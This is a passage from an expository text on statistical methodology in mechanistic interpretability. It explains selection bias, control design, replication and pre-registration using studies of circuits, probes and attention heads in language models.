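If a circuit outperforms Shi's random circuits, it is better than a typical subset of the network. But those random circuits weren't selected by a search, and a fair control has to repeat the search that found the circuit, as in the max-statistic test.

Skipping this step biases the comparison toward the real labels. Suppose a researcher tests a probe at 32 layers, none of which contains the information, and compares the best accuracy with that of a single probe trained on shuffled labels. If the noise is independent, all 33 accuracies are equally likely to be the highest, so the best real-label probe will beat the control 32 times out of 33. More shuffles do not solve the problem if each is tested at only one layer. With *m* locations searched and *B* single controls, the best location beats all the controls with probability *m*/(*m* + *B*).

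| Comparison when no layer has any information | Chance of beating all 19 controls |
|---|---|
| Best of 32 layers against one layer from each of 19 shuffles | 63% |
| Best of 32 layers against the best of 32 from each of 19 shuffles | 5% |
| Chosen layer, scored on new prompts, against one layer from each of 19 shuffles | 5% |

Beating all 19 controls would normally mean *p* = 0.05, but in the first row it happens in most studies where there is no effect. If the search covers 1,024 heads and the controls are 99 random heads scored on the same prompts, the selected head will beat every control 91 percent of the time when there is no effect, although the apparent p-value would be 0.01. The last row shows that using held-out prompts also removes this bias.

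Li and colleagues built a control that repeats their whole search. The search ranks all 384 heads, tests the top 192 one at a time, and assembles a set of up to 12 from the best 48. For the control, they randomly swapped the labels "more Bs" and "fewer Bs" within pairs of strings, reran the search, and scored the result on separate strings whose labels they had also swapped. In 99 trials, no set scored as high as the real one, so the p-value was 0.01, the lowest that 99 trials can give.

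They could run this test for only one of their four letter orders. In the other three, the order is fixed, so each condition has only one possible string. Processing that string 48 times gives 48 rows of data but only one independent observation. The test also doesn't show that the selected heads are the only ones that could produce the effect.

Investigators often compare a steering vector with a random vector of equal length to test whether any disturbance of that size would change the output. If they choose the layer and strength that work best for the steering vector and test the random vector only there, the comparison favors the steering vector. They should either search the same settings for the random vector or test both vectors on new prompts.

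A random vector can also be too weak a control. In a space of 768 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any given direction is typically about 0.04, so it mostly points in directions along which the model's activations hardly vary. A stricter control is a vector computed the same way as the real one, but from prompts with shuffled labels, and then scaled to the same length. Such a vector tends to follow directions that the model uses.

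### Dead salmons in random networks

Shuffled labels show what a search finds when the labels have no connection to the inputs, but not whether a result depends on anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) addresses this problem by using networks with random weights.

The paper's demonstration used an untrained version of BERT, an older language model. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from movie reviews and averaged its activations over the words of each sentence. At every layer, they correlated the main directions of variation in these averages with whether the review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5 percent level without correction for multiple comparisons. A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

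These two results have different causes. The correlations are weak and, according to the paper, would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests, so this part resembles the salmon study. The probe's success, however, can reflect a real association between activations and sentiment. A network with random weights scrambles its input but does not erase it, so a review containing "terrible" still produces different activations from one containing "wonderful". Neither a correction for multiple comparisons nor held-out sentences would remove this association, but it would not show that the network had learned about sentiment.

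The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, and correcting for multiple comparisons removes only part of one.

| Failure | What goes wrong | What correcting for multiple comparisons does |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Results vary with the data, random seed or settings, or a search produces false alarms | Controls the false alarms but not the other variation |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly | Nothing |
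| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Nothing |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | A probe can read a property, and the researcher claims that the network computes it | Nothing |

Comparing the trained network with random networks addresses much of the last failure. The researcher runs the same method on many randomized copies of the network and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one. The researcher then computes the p-value from this count, as with shuffled labels, but here randomizes the network and keeps the true labels.

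The paper applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

| What the probe predicts | Trained model against guessing | Trained model against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review, from BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech of a word, from BERT | Accuracy highest in the middle layers | Only the middle layers significantly better |
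| Latitude and longitude of a place, from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model | Much better even before the first layer | Clearly better by the final layers |

The sentiment result shows that the probe's accuracy was poor evidence of anything BERT had learned. It does not show that BERT ignores sentiment, because BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a test on 1,000 sentences may have missed a moderate difference. The paper also tested each layer separately. A claim about the best layer should rest on a comparison between the score of BERT's best layer and the score of each random network's own best layer.

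For the geography task, the researchers randomized the layers but kept the trained word vectors. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in coordinates, and a probe on the output of the last random layer still explained about 38 percent. This control tests what the trained layers add to the word vectors. Randomizing the word vectors too would test what training as a whole contributed, so researchers have to report which weights they randomized.

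The method doesn't require training any of the random copies, but running hundreds of them may still take too much compute for a large model. The paper suggests versions that need less, such as randomizing a single block or applying a random rotation to the residual stream at one layer. A rotation is a suitable control for claims about individual neurons because it mixes them together. It would be useless as a control for a linear probe because it preserves all the information the probe can read.

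Comparing against random networks does not help choose between explanations that fit equally well. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that receives an input *X* of 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. Both would beat any random network. Testing more prompts would not separate them, and neither would preferring the smaller circuit, because they are the same size.

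In this example, one more intervention shows which circuit is correct. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1. The circuit with only B wrongly predicts 0, as does the circuit with only A if the researcher sets B to 1 instead. Only the circuit with both components predicts every result. In a large network, researchers rarely know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits. Until they find such an intervention, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits, even if the method returned only one.

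## Repeating the result with new prompts, methods and models

A location can pass a held-out test and every control and still depend partly on the prompts, method and model the researcher used. Replication checks for this by changing one of them at a time, so reporting that a finding replicated means little unless the researcher says what changed.

| What the researcher does | What success supports | What remains open |
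|---|---|---|
| Measures the frozen location on new prompts | The effect there is real and roughly this large | Another search might choose a different location |
| Repeats the whole search on new prompts | The search finds this location reliably | The method may favor this location whatever the prompts |
| Studies the same question with another defensible method | The location does not depend on one set of analysis choices | Both methods may share a flaw |
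| Repeats the study in another model | The finding is not peculiar to one model | Models trained on similar data may share it for that reason |

Measuring a frozen location on new prompts repeats the held-out test, ideally with prompts that someone else wrote. If the original estimate came from the search data, the new one will usually be smaller. In the earlier example, a head's true effect is 2 standard errors, but its estimate averages 4.3 when it passes a Bonferroni threshold for 1,024 heads. A researcher who believes the 4.3 and repeats the test with the same number of prompts, using a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, will expect a significant result more than 99 percent of the time. The actual chance is 64 percent, so a single non-significant replication is weak evidence against the head. Planning for an effect half as large as the reported one avoids most of this problem, but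 it requires four times as many prompts.

### Why repeated searches can agree on a false score

Suppose five research groups each train a probe at each of 32 layers, test the probes on 200 prompts of their own, and report the best layer's accuracy. No layer contains the information, and the noise is independent. Each group will report about 0.57, as in the earlier calculation. The five results look consistent, and their average would be about 4.6 standard errors above chance. Pooling more groups would narrow the error bar but leave the average too high, because every group made the same upward error.

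The groups could fix this without collecting new data by scoring each group's chosen layer on the other four groups' prompts. The average then falls to 0.50.

Agreement about the location is better evidence than agreement about the score. If all layers in a 32-layer model are equally noisy, two groups will name the same layer by chance once in 32 times, and five groups will all do so about once in a million. But chance agreement is more likely when one layer has noisier scores, because that layer tends to rank first more often in every search. Groups that reuse one another's templates are also more likely to agree, because their results share the templates' quirks.

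Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits from repeated searches overlap in their connections. They varied the searches by resampling one data set, generating new data sets, and paraphrasing the prompts. Their measure of overlap was the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

| How the prompts changed | Average overlap of two circuits | Prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the model's |
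|---|---|---|
| Resampled with replacement | 56% | 44% |
| New data sets of the same kind | 79% | 30% |
| Paraphrased | 80% | 15% |

The order of the rows is odd, because two resamples should differ about as much as two fresh data sets of the same size. The rows also cover different tasks, since Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement. It is safer to conclude that a repeated search recovers much of a circuit but seldom all of it. Circuits varied more in two Llama models with a billion parameters than in GPT-2 Small.

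### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

The best-known test of giving the same data to different analysts comes from brain imaging. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the scans of 108 people who had made decisions involving risk. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, using its usual methods. No two teams analyzed the scans in the same way.

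For one hypothesis, 84 percent of teams reported a significant result, compared with 6 percent for three others and between 21 and 37 percent for the remaining five. On average, 20 percent of teams disagreed with the majority. At least four teams found a significant effect for every hypothesis, so a researcher who wanted a positive result for any of them could have found a respectable analysis that gave one.

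Researchers in the field overestimated how often teams would report the effects. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues ran markets in which researchers bet on the share of teams that would report each effect. Team members predicted 60 percent on average, and researchers outside the teams predicted 69 percent, but the actual average was below a third.

The teams' underlying results were more alike than their conclusions. Among voxels that at least one team had marked as active, two teams' maps typically overlapped by 0 to 6 percent, depending on the hypothesis. Before thresholding, the average correlation between maps was 0.18 to 0.52 overall and 0.44 to 0.85 within the largest group of similar maps. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps statistically, they found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses.

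Applying the same threshold and the same definition of each region to every team's map left a similar amount of disagreement, so differences in thresholds don't fully explain it. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams had maps that ran opposite to the majority's, and four of those teams had failed to separate the effect of a possible gain from general activity during the task.

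*Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that imaging papers should show results below the threshold in fainter color instead of hiding them. It cites an earlier reanalysis in which the 70 teams' maps showed more consistency when displayed this way.

A circuit is also a thresholded map, because it includes only the connections that scored above a cut-off. Suppose two methods score every connection in a model and their scores have a correlation of 0.9. If the scores are normally distributed and each method keeps its top 1 percent, the two circuits will have an overlap of about 37 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, the overlap will be about 7 percent. If researchers publish the scores of all connections as well as the circuit, others can tell whether two methods really disagree or differ only near the cut-off.

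The 70 teams may have faced an unusually complicated kind of data. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covered a wider range, sampling 100 published studies from several fields and obtaining at least five independent reanalyses of each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74 percent reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite effect. Only 34 percent of the effect sizes that could be compared were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Effects in the reanalyses also tended to be smaller, averaging 0.49 compared with 0.73 in the original studies. The original researchers may have favored analyses that gave larger effects, or the reanalysts may have favored ones that gave smaller effects.

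### Changing the method of circuit discovery

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the settings of circuit discovery. In one Llama model, they compared seven configurations on completing a date with a later year. Two configurations gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections that had only 3 in common. Yet the circuits reproduced the model's answers almost equally well, failing on 19 and 20 percent of prompts. On the indirect object task, circuits of 9 and 6 connections shared only one, but both were poor, failing on 69 percent of prompts. For subject-verb agreement, the configurations gave much more similar circuits.

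In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried thousands of configurations. The study examines whether circuits could serve as evidence under the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such evidence would be little use if a second competent analyst with the same model and software would contradict it.

Mahale used the indirect object task in GPT-2 Small and varied seven choices: the discovery objective, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the rule for the circuit's size, the version of the prompt, and the random seed that selects the prompts. Every option came from published software. Mahale recorded the plan publicly before the main run. The plan contained 18,480 combinations, but one discovery objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met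 the size rule, so 7,561 were usable.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate (early, middle or late) and how many components are involved (sparse, moderate or distributed). If *n*_c specifications give statement *c* and there are *N* in total, the chance that two of them give different statements is

1 − Σ *n*_c(*n*_c − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

This came to 73.2 percent, compared with a maximum of about 89 percent for nine possible statements. The most common statement, from 41.1 percent of specifications, was that the behavior depends on many components, mainly in early layers. Another 28.5 percent gave the second most common statement, that it depends on few components, mainly in late layers. Mahale had proposed accepting a statement as evidence only if at least 80 percent of specifications agree on it, and every statement fell well below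 that threshold.

Standardizing any one choice helped little, but comparing only circuits of equal size helped a great deal.

| What the comparison holds fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with the statement naming only the layers | 27.1% |
| Circuit size, using random circuits instead | 42.3% |

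Discovered circuits gave more consistent statements than random circuits of the same size. Without matching for size, random circuits gave the more consistent statements, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the model and always produces the same statement. Mahale warns against drawing conclusions from that reversal.

Size also explains much of the conflict between early and late layers. Every circuit with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, and the published counts imply that these large circuits account for 2,692 of the 3,107 statements about early layers and many components. A circuit with 10,000 connections includes almost a third of the model, so it hardly localizes anything. But size cannot explain the last 27.1 percent. Among circuits with 2,000 or fewer connections, 34 to 58 percent of pairs of equal-sized circuits led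 to different full statements.

The median overlap between two circuits was 4 percent, but this is less damaging than it seems because the circuits differ so much in size. In 47 percent of pairs, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap could not exceed 4 percent even if the larger contained all of the smaller. If this had been true of every pair, the median would still have been only 5 percent. The average overlap, which is more informative, was 14 percent, compared with a maximum of 29 percent for circuits of these sizes.

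Mahale also notes that the study covers one model and one task, and that more than half of the specifications produced no circuit. The failure rate was 78 percent for one evaluation metric and 0.3 percent for another. As a result, a metric that was meant to account for a quarter of the specifications accounted for 52 percent of the usable ones.

### When different circuits do the same computation

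If several circuits explain one computation equally well, disagreement about their connections may not matter much. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports such a case in a copying task, where the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The researchers ran one discovery method on words from four frequency bands and on a mixture. With three sets of prompts for each of these five conditions and five Pythia models, this gave 75 circuits.

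In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 37 percent on average, only slightly less than the 39 percent for circuits from the same band but different prompts. Yet a circuit found on one set of prompts was about as accurate on another set from the same band, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. The researchers also started with the connections found in every condition and added those found in only one. These additions raised accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on the band they came from, so they were not specialized for rare or common words.

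To check that the method could detect specialized circuits, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized answer, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Ablations in six of these models confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 percent, compared with 21 percent for circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

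Mahale tested whether the circuits for the indirect object task were interchangeable in this way and concluded that they were not. Two circuits agreed on whether a prompt's answer was right or wrong 60 percent of the time, but circuits that made unrelated errors would agree almost as often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Mahale's value was 0.015.

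The studies reached opposite conclusions partly because they varied different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the words and kept the discovery method, ablation and size rule fixed, whereas Mahale mostly changed the analysis. Different analyses can measure different things about the model, so there is less reason to expect equivalent results.

The circuits also differed in how well they did the task. In the copying study, all circuits from the four larger models recovered at least 80 percent of the full model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had ten connections, and circuits of that size were right on about 51 percent of prompts, close to the rate from guessing between the two names. If two circuits cannot do the task, there is no shared computation for a comparison to find. Mahale used gradient-based discovery methods, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that one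 such method, held to the same circuit sizes, recovered 2 to 15 percent of the accuracy of the larger models.

Poor circuits cannot be the whole explanation, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where Mahale's circuits were right on up to 95 percent of prompts. The studies also measured sameness differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of prompts in the larger models. But the circuits' average accuracies were between 88 and 96 percent, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79 to 92 percent of prompts even if their errors were unrelated. Measured by kappa, the copying circuits might not look interchangeable either.

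The evidence for a shared computation in the copying task therefore comes from testing how well connections found in one condition work in the others, and from a separate experiment in the intact models. In that experiment, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from another prompt. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same frequency band. The study covers one model family and would miss differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

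Calculating kappa for the copying circuits and testing Mahale's more accurate circuits on one another's prompts would show how much of the conflict remains. Under either explanation, a single run does not justify calling its result *the* circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends doing at least three runs and keeping the connections that most of them find. In the paper's larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

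### How the comparison itself can mislead

An overlap score depends on details that papers often omit. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model and one in which 75 percent of the weights were zero, listing the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit. The two lists had an average overlap of 0.67, equivalent to eight shared heads out of ten.

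However, many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by choosing the head with the lowest number. If hundreds of heads tie for the last places on both lists, this rule fills those places with the same heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, without changing the circuits or the scores, the overlap fell to 0.03.

Sheng and Fu also measured how well repeated searches in one model agreed on the ten highest-scoring groups of connections. The overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, but in the model with mostly zero weights, random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples exceeds 0.8. That guideline applies to individual connections, not groups, but Sheng and Fu's result shows why any such figure should be compared with a random baseline.

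Two papers could also report the same circuit but disagree about whether it works, because they test it by different rules. When testing a circuit, many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every component in it, including those that the search rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the connections common to all conditions, tested alone, had an accuracy of 12 to 62 percent, depending on the model. Restoring the rejected connections of the same components raised this to between 51 and 99 percent.

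### What counts as the same location in another model

Head numbers do not carry over from one model to another, so a researcher replicating a finding in a new model must first define what counts as the same location. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways components of two models can correspond.

| Kind of correspondence | What the two components have in common |
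|---|---|
| Function | They do the same job |
| Position | They are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
| Development | They appear at the same stage of training |
| Relation | They interact with other components in the same way |
| Configuration | They occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations |

Trott regards a shared function as the minimum for calling two components the same. Other kinds of correspondence are additional claims, and one can fail while another holds. The audit of steering in 17 models, for instance, found that the models corresponded in relative depth, since each responded best to steering about four-fifths of the way through its layers.

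To illustrate the scheme, Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Trott ran them on English stories at 16 points in training and scored each head by the average share of a token's attention that went to the token before it.

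In all four model sizes, a head with a high score appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. The growth curves of the highest-scoring head had an average correlation of 0.99 between versions of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Such high correlations are partly expected, because any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly. The head's position was less consistent. In the smallest model, it was in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. A claim about the exact layer of such heads would therefore have failed to replicate, unlike a claim that they appear early in training.

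Trott also found that larger models had higher peaks. Part of this may come from the search, which covers 384 heads in the 410-million-parameter model and 48 in the 70-million-parameter one. Trott notes that the scores measure where heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. These heads therefore meet the functional standard only provisionally.

Replicating a result in a new model requires a new search, and therefore a new held-out test. Before searching, the researcher should choose which kind of correspondence between the models would count as a replication. Someone who searches first and then looks for a resemblance has five chances to find one, one for each kind of correspondence.

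The choice of models limits the conclusion just as the choice of prompts does. Testing nine versions of a model that differ only in their starting weights shows whether a finding depends on those weights. Testing models of several sizes trained on the same data adds evidence about size, but testing whether the data or the network's design matters requires a different model family. Counting five Pythia models as five independent replications would repeat the mistake of counting prompts from one template as independent.

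### What pre-registration fixes

A pre-registration is a dated public record of a study's plan, made before the study begins. For a replication at a frozen location, it should give the location, the intervention, the metric, the expected direction, the smallest effect that would matter, the source of the prompts, and the rules for discarding any. Readers can then check whether the researcher changed these after seeing the results. The registration also makes an unreported failure easier to notice.

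Pre-registration does not make analysts agree. If each of the 70 imaging teams had registered its own plan and followed it exactly, their conclusions would still have differed. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues therefore recommend pre-registration alongside shared data and code, and propose running several analyses of any complex data set.

Preregistering a test does not make its measure informative. Mahale preregistered a test of whether statements about circuits differ more often than the circuits' answers do. Across all pairs, the gap was 33 percentage points, well above the registered threshold of 10. Among circuits of equal size, the gap fell short of the threshold at six of the ten sizes, including five where it was negative. Mahale reported the planned result and published the breakdown by size that undermines it.

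The date on a registered plan doesn't prove that nobody looked at the results first, because anyone can download a public model and run the experiment privately before registering the plan. Mahale disclosed a small trial run that had already shown how unevenly the size rule would discard specifications. A replicator can reduce this doubt by asking someone else to write the test prompts after the plan is public.

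Registering the criteria for success matters most when the model changes, because a partial match is easy to describe as a replication. Mahale has registered a second study with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, along with criteria for what would count as replicating or refuting the first result. Mahale had not run the study as of August 2026.

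## Checking a finished localization study

A reader can rarely repeat a published search, but the methods section and appendices usually contain enough to judge whether the main number is inflated. Kriegeskorte's decision procedure helps someone who is planning an analysis. Someone reading a finished one can ask these questions in order:

1. How many locations did the researchers search? The count should include every layer, head, strength, metric and training checkpoint they tried, even those missing from the final table.
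2. On which examples did they search? Prompts from one template, or about one question, are related even if no prompt appears twice.
3. By what score did they rank the locations, and how closely is it related to the number they report?
4. What did they freeze before the final test? This should cover the location, the number of components, the intervention, and any vector or average activation it uses.
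5. On which examples did they measure the headline number, the one in the abstract?
6. Against what control did they compare it, and did the control go through the same search?

If the main result was measured on the same examples used to search for the location, the number of locations searched and the standard error give a rough limit on how much the result is inflated on average. Missing information does not prove an error. The released code may supply it, or the authors may reply to an email, as most did when Vul and colleagues wrote to them.

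Readers will find it hardest to check which choices the researchers fixed in advance, because anyone can claim to have chosen a layer beforehand. Two recent studies left better evidence than a claim. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) had a dated plan for each model, saved in Git, a system that records changes to files. Each plan fixed the data split, the layers, six predictions and a numerical pass mark for each prediction. The paper reports every outcome, including the failed predictions. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, software enforced the plan. It assigned 2,116 items to development, selection and test sets by a fixed formula, and it blocked further test runs after three specified ones.

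### Heads chosen on three kinds of cue and tested on a fourth

Language models often abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied four such cues in multiple-choice questions: a user suggests an answer, the prompt attributes a false earlier answer to the model, it adds an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, or it shows the same question earlier with a wrong label. They call a switch from the correct option to the cued one a flip. They claim that all four cues work largely through the same few attention heads.

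The researchers tested all 416 heads in 13 middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B. One at a time, they replaced each head's output at the last token with its output on the same question without the cue, and counted how many of the answers the cue had flipped became correct again. They then patched the best eight heads together on a test set of flipped answers. This reversed 92 percent of the flips, while patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 percent.

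The paper discloses that 20 percent of Llama's test flips were also used to select the heads. The patch reversed 92 percent of the test flips overall. Even if it reversed every reused flip, it must have reversed (0.92 − 0.20)/0.80, or 90 percent, of the others, so the overlap can have raised the overall rate by only about two points.

In a stricter test, Gupta and colleagues left out one kind of cue at a time, ranked the heads using the other three, and patched the top eight on flips caused by the one left out.

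| Cue left out of the search | Flips reversed, Llama-3.1-8B | Flips reversed, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer | 90% | 75% |
| False earlier answer | 98% | 60% |
| Irrelevant fact | 81% | 69% |
| Wrongly labeled example | 93% | 69% |

Random sets of heads reversed 1 to 6 percent of flips on average. Each figure in the table comes from only 32 to 40 flips, so the Gemma figures are uncertain by about 15 points either way, and the differences between Gemma's cues may be noise. The gap between selected and random heads is far too large to be noise.

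This result supports the claim that, in these two models, heads found with some cues also matter for another. It is weaker evidence about new questions because, as the researchers note, a test flip may share its question with a selection flip under a different cue. They had also planned to compare each figure with the recovery on that cue when the search included it, but they had not stored those values, so they used the overall recovery instead. All eight figures were within 15 points of the overall recovery.

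Another problem would remain even with entirely new questions. The patch brings in a head's output from a prompt that the model answered correctly, so it may supply the correct answer as well as remove the cue's influence. Dahiya and Blondin avoided this confound by averaging over many names. If the eight heads help to write the chosen letter in any multiple-choice question, patching them would restore the right answer whatever the cue was. Patching in an average over uncued prompts with different correct letters would test this explanation.

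Some of the paper's other results fit this explanation. When the models had to answer with an option's text instead of its letter, patching the circuit reversed only 20 percent of flips in a smaller Gemma model and 15 percent in Llama, though this was still more than patching random heads did. Replacing a single head's output with its average, which does not supply the correct answer to a particular question, also had little effect. In four of five models, replacing the output of the best of 40 to 50 heads reduced the switching rate by at most 0.01 more than replacing that of a random head. In the fifth, OLMo-2-7B, the switching rate fell from 0.58 to 0.48, but accuracy without a cue also fell from 1.00 to 0.83. The weak results could also mean that other heads compensate for the missing one. Either way, they rule out a claim that the behavior depends on any single head tested.

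The paper also shows why a reader should check whether the control changed during the study. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues compared versions of a model from before and after its last stage of training, which made it more responsive to cues. Exchanging the two versions' attention patterns in six middle layers moved 61 to 73 percent of the difference in two model families. Their preset rule required these layers to have more than twice the effect of the strongest control. One family, Tulu, failed this test because random sets of layers that included layer 17 moved 63 to 74 percent. Layer 17 contains an important head of the circuit, so the researchers drew new random sets without it, and none of these moved as much as 30 percent.

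They report both rounds. The second round supports the claim that the six layers matter more than layers outside the circuit, but not the claim that the difference lies only in those six, because the first round had already found another place where an intervention worked about as well.

### One frozen set and one selected head

Dahiya and Blondin studied the indirect object task early in training, when the model ranks the repeated name above the correct one, and reported two localization results from different designs.

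| Question | Heads that copy the repeated name | Head that later suppresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Locations searched | All 128 to 384 heads, depending on the model | The same |
| Search examples | A selection set | Prompts from the end-of-training evaluation |
| Score | Whether replacing the head improves two measures | Drop in logit difference after replacing the head |
| What they froze | All 12 to 22 heads that passed | The one head with the largest drop |
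| Headline number measured on | New names and new templates | The same quantity that selected the head |
| Control | 200 matched sets, in two models | Random heads, in a later experiment |

To pass, a copying head had to increase both the probability of the correct name and its lead over two other names. The researchers used only the direction of each change, so they didn't have to choose a threshold. They then used another set of prompts to rank the heads that passed, and froze the list. For the final test, they computed each head's replacement activation on one group of names and templates and measured the effect of the replacement on another group.

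Replacing the frozen heads raised the logit difference by 0.18 to 0.80 in the four models. Selection cannot have inflated these numbers, so they support the claim that the set as a whole favored the wrong name. They are much weaker evidence about each individual head, because a head whose measured changes were pure noise would pass the screen about a quarter of the time, or more often if the two measures tend to rise together. The intervals are also based on only three or four templates, too few to conclude much about other wordings.

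The researchers also searched across training checkpoints and chose the one with the lowest accuracy, which can exaggerate the dip. They therefore picked the checkpoint using one set of names and checked it with another, and this led to the same checkpoint. With new names and new templates, accuracy at that checkpoint was 34 percent, compared with 32 percent on the original prompts and 50 percent for guessing.

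To find the suppressing head, the researchers replaced each head's output at the end of training and chose the head whose replacement did the most damage. In the 160-million-parameter model, replacing that head's output lowered the logit difference by 2.66. The paper calls this effect "selection-conditioned" and does not present it as confirmation.

The independent evidence comes from a different experiment, in which Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's fully trained parameters into the early model. This closed 35 to 68 percent of the gap between the early and final logit differences, depending on model size, while copying eight random heads closed between −5 and 11 percent. The transplant could have failed even though the head had a large effect at the end of training. The result therefore supports the claim that what the head learned is enough to improve the early model substantially. It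 does not show that no other head would do as well, because the random heads were chosen from a set that excluded the 20 heads that most strongly promote the correct name.

### Wording a result whose selection bias remains

If no fresh examples exist, or researchers have already looked at all of them, they can still report the result if they state the number and how they chose the location in the same sentence. Someone who reads only the abstract won't see a warning in an appendix. The examples below are invented, except for the one about shared test items, which uses Llama's figures.

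| Situation | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Selected and measured on the same prompts | "Head 7 had the largest effect of 144 heads, 0.18. The same prompts selected the head, so this is probably an overestimate." |
| Significant after correction for the search, with no separate estimate of size | "At least one of the 32 layers has an effect (corrected *p* = 0.03). The size at the best layer is uncorrected." |
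| Some test items also used in selection | "The heads reversed 92% of flips. One fifth of these flips also helped to select the heads. On the rest, the figure is at least 90%." |
| Setting chosen on development data, tested on new data | "At the layer and strength chosen on development data, accuracy on new prompts rose by 4 points. Other settings may differ." |

The last case is different because the number has no selection bias. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use software tools, describes this situation. The researchers chose the type of correction, the method and the strength before opening their sealed test data. The paper says that every test result "conditions on that disclosed selection" and calls this legitimate but not blind. The researchers also excluded two other types of correction before the test and did not report either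 as confirmed afterward. One of these types could not have failed its safety check, because the test data contained no cases in which the intervention could do the harm being checked for.

Any of these sentences is more useful than a vague caution such as "Results should be interpreted with care," which leaves the reader unsure which number is too high or by how much.

### When the main claim survives a circular number

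*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* notes that a circular number may be tangential to a paper's main result or may severely distort it. A simple check is to remove the number and see what evidence still supports the claim. Without the figure of 2.66, Dahiya and Blondin still have the transplant as evidence. If a paper's only evidence is the effect of its top-ranked head, removing that number leaves the claim unsupported.

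A claim can also hold up because the possible bias is too small to explain the result. If none of 144 heads had any effect, the largest measured effect would average about 2.6 standard errors. For selection alone to produce a drop of 2.66 logits, the standard error would have to be about one logit, more than a quarter of the model's average logit difference of 3.79. The exact size of the head's effect is uncertain, but it is hard to believe that the head does nothing.

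Selection can strengthen a negative result. If the best of 50 heads still does no better than a random head, as in four of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, the upward bias from selection cannot explain the small effect. The head may still have an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

Comparisons are more vulnerable to selection. If researchers chose a head using arithmetic prompts, a real effect on arithmetic isn't enough to support a claim that the head matters less for grammar, because selection inflated only the measured effect on arithmetic. The brain-imaging study of jealousy had the same problem. Rankings of layers, trends across model sizes and claims about how much of a behavior a component explains are also vulnerable because they depend on the size of the effect, which selection distorts.

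### Proposals for disclosure

A reader can answer the six questions only if the paper supplies the facts. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) ask researchers to also disclose their identification assumptions, which are the conditions that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from the data. For patching, they list three: the chosen components account for every causal path, the patch does not activate a normally dormant path, and the metric captures the behavior in question.

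They would require a paper to

- state in the abstract whether its claim is causal,
- name the strategy that supports the claim,
- list the assumptions in a numbered section,
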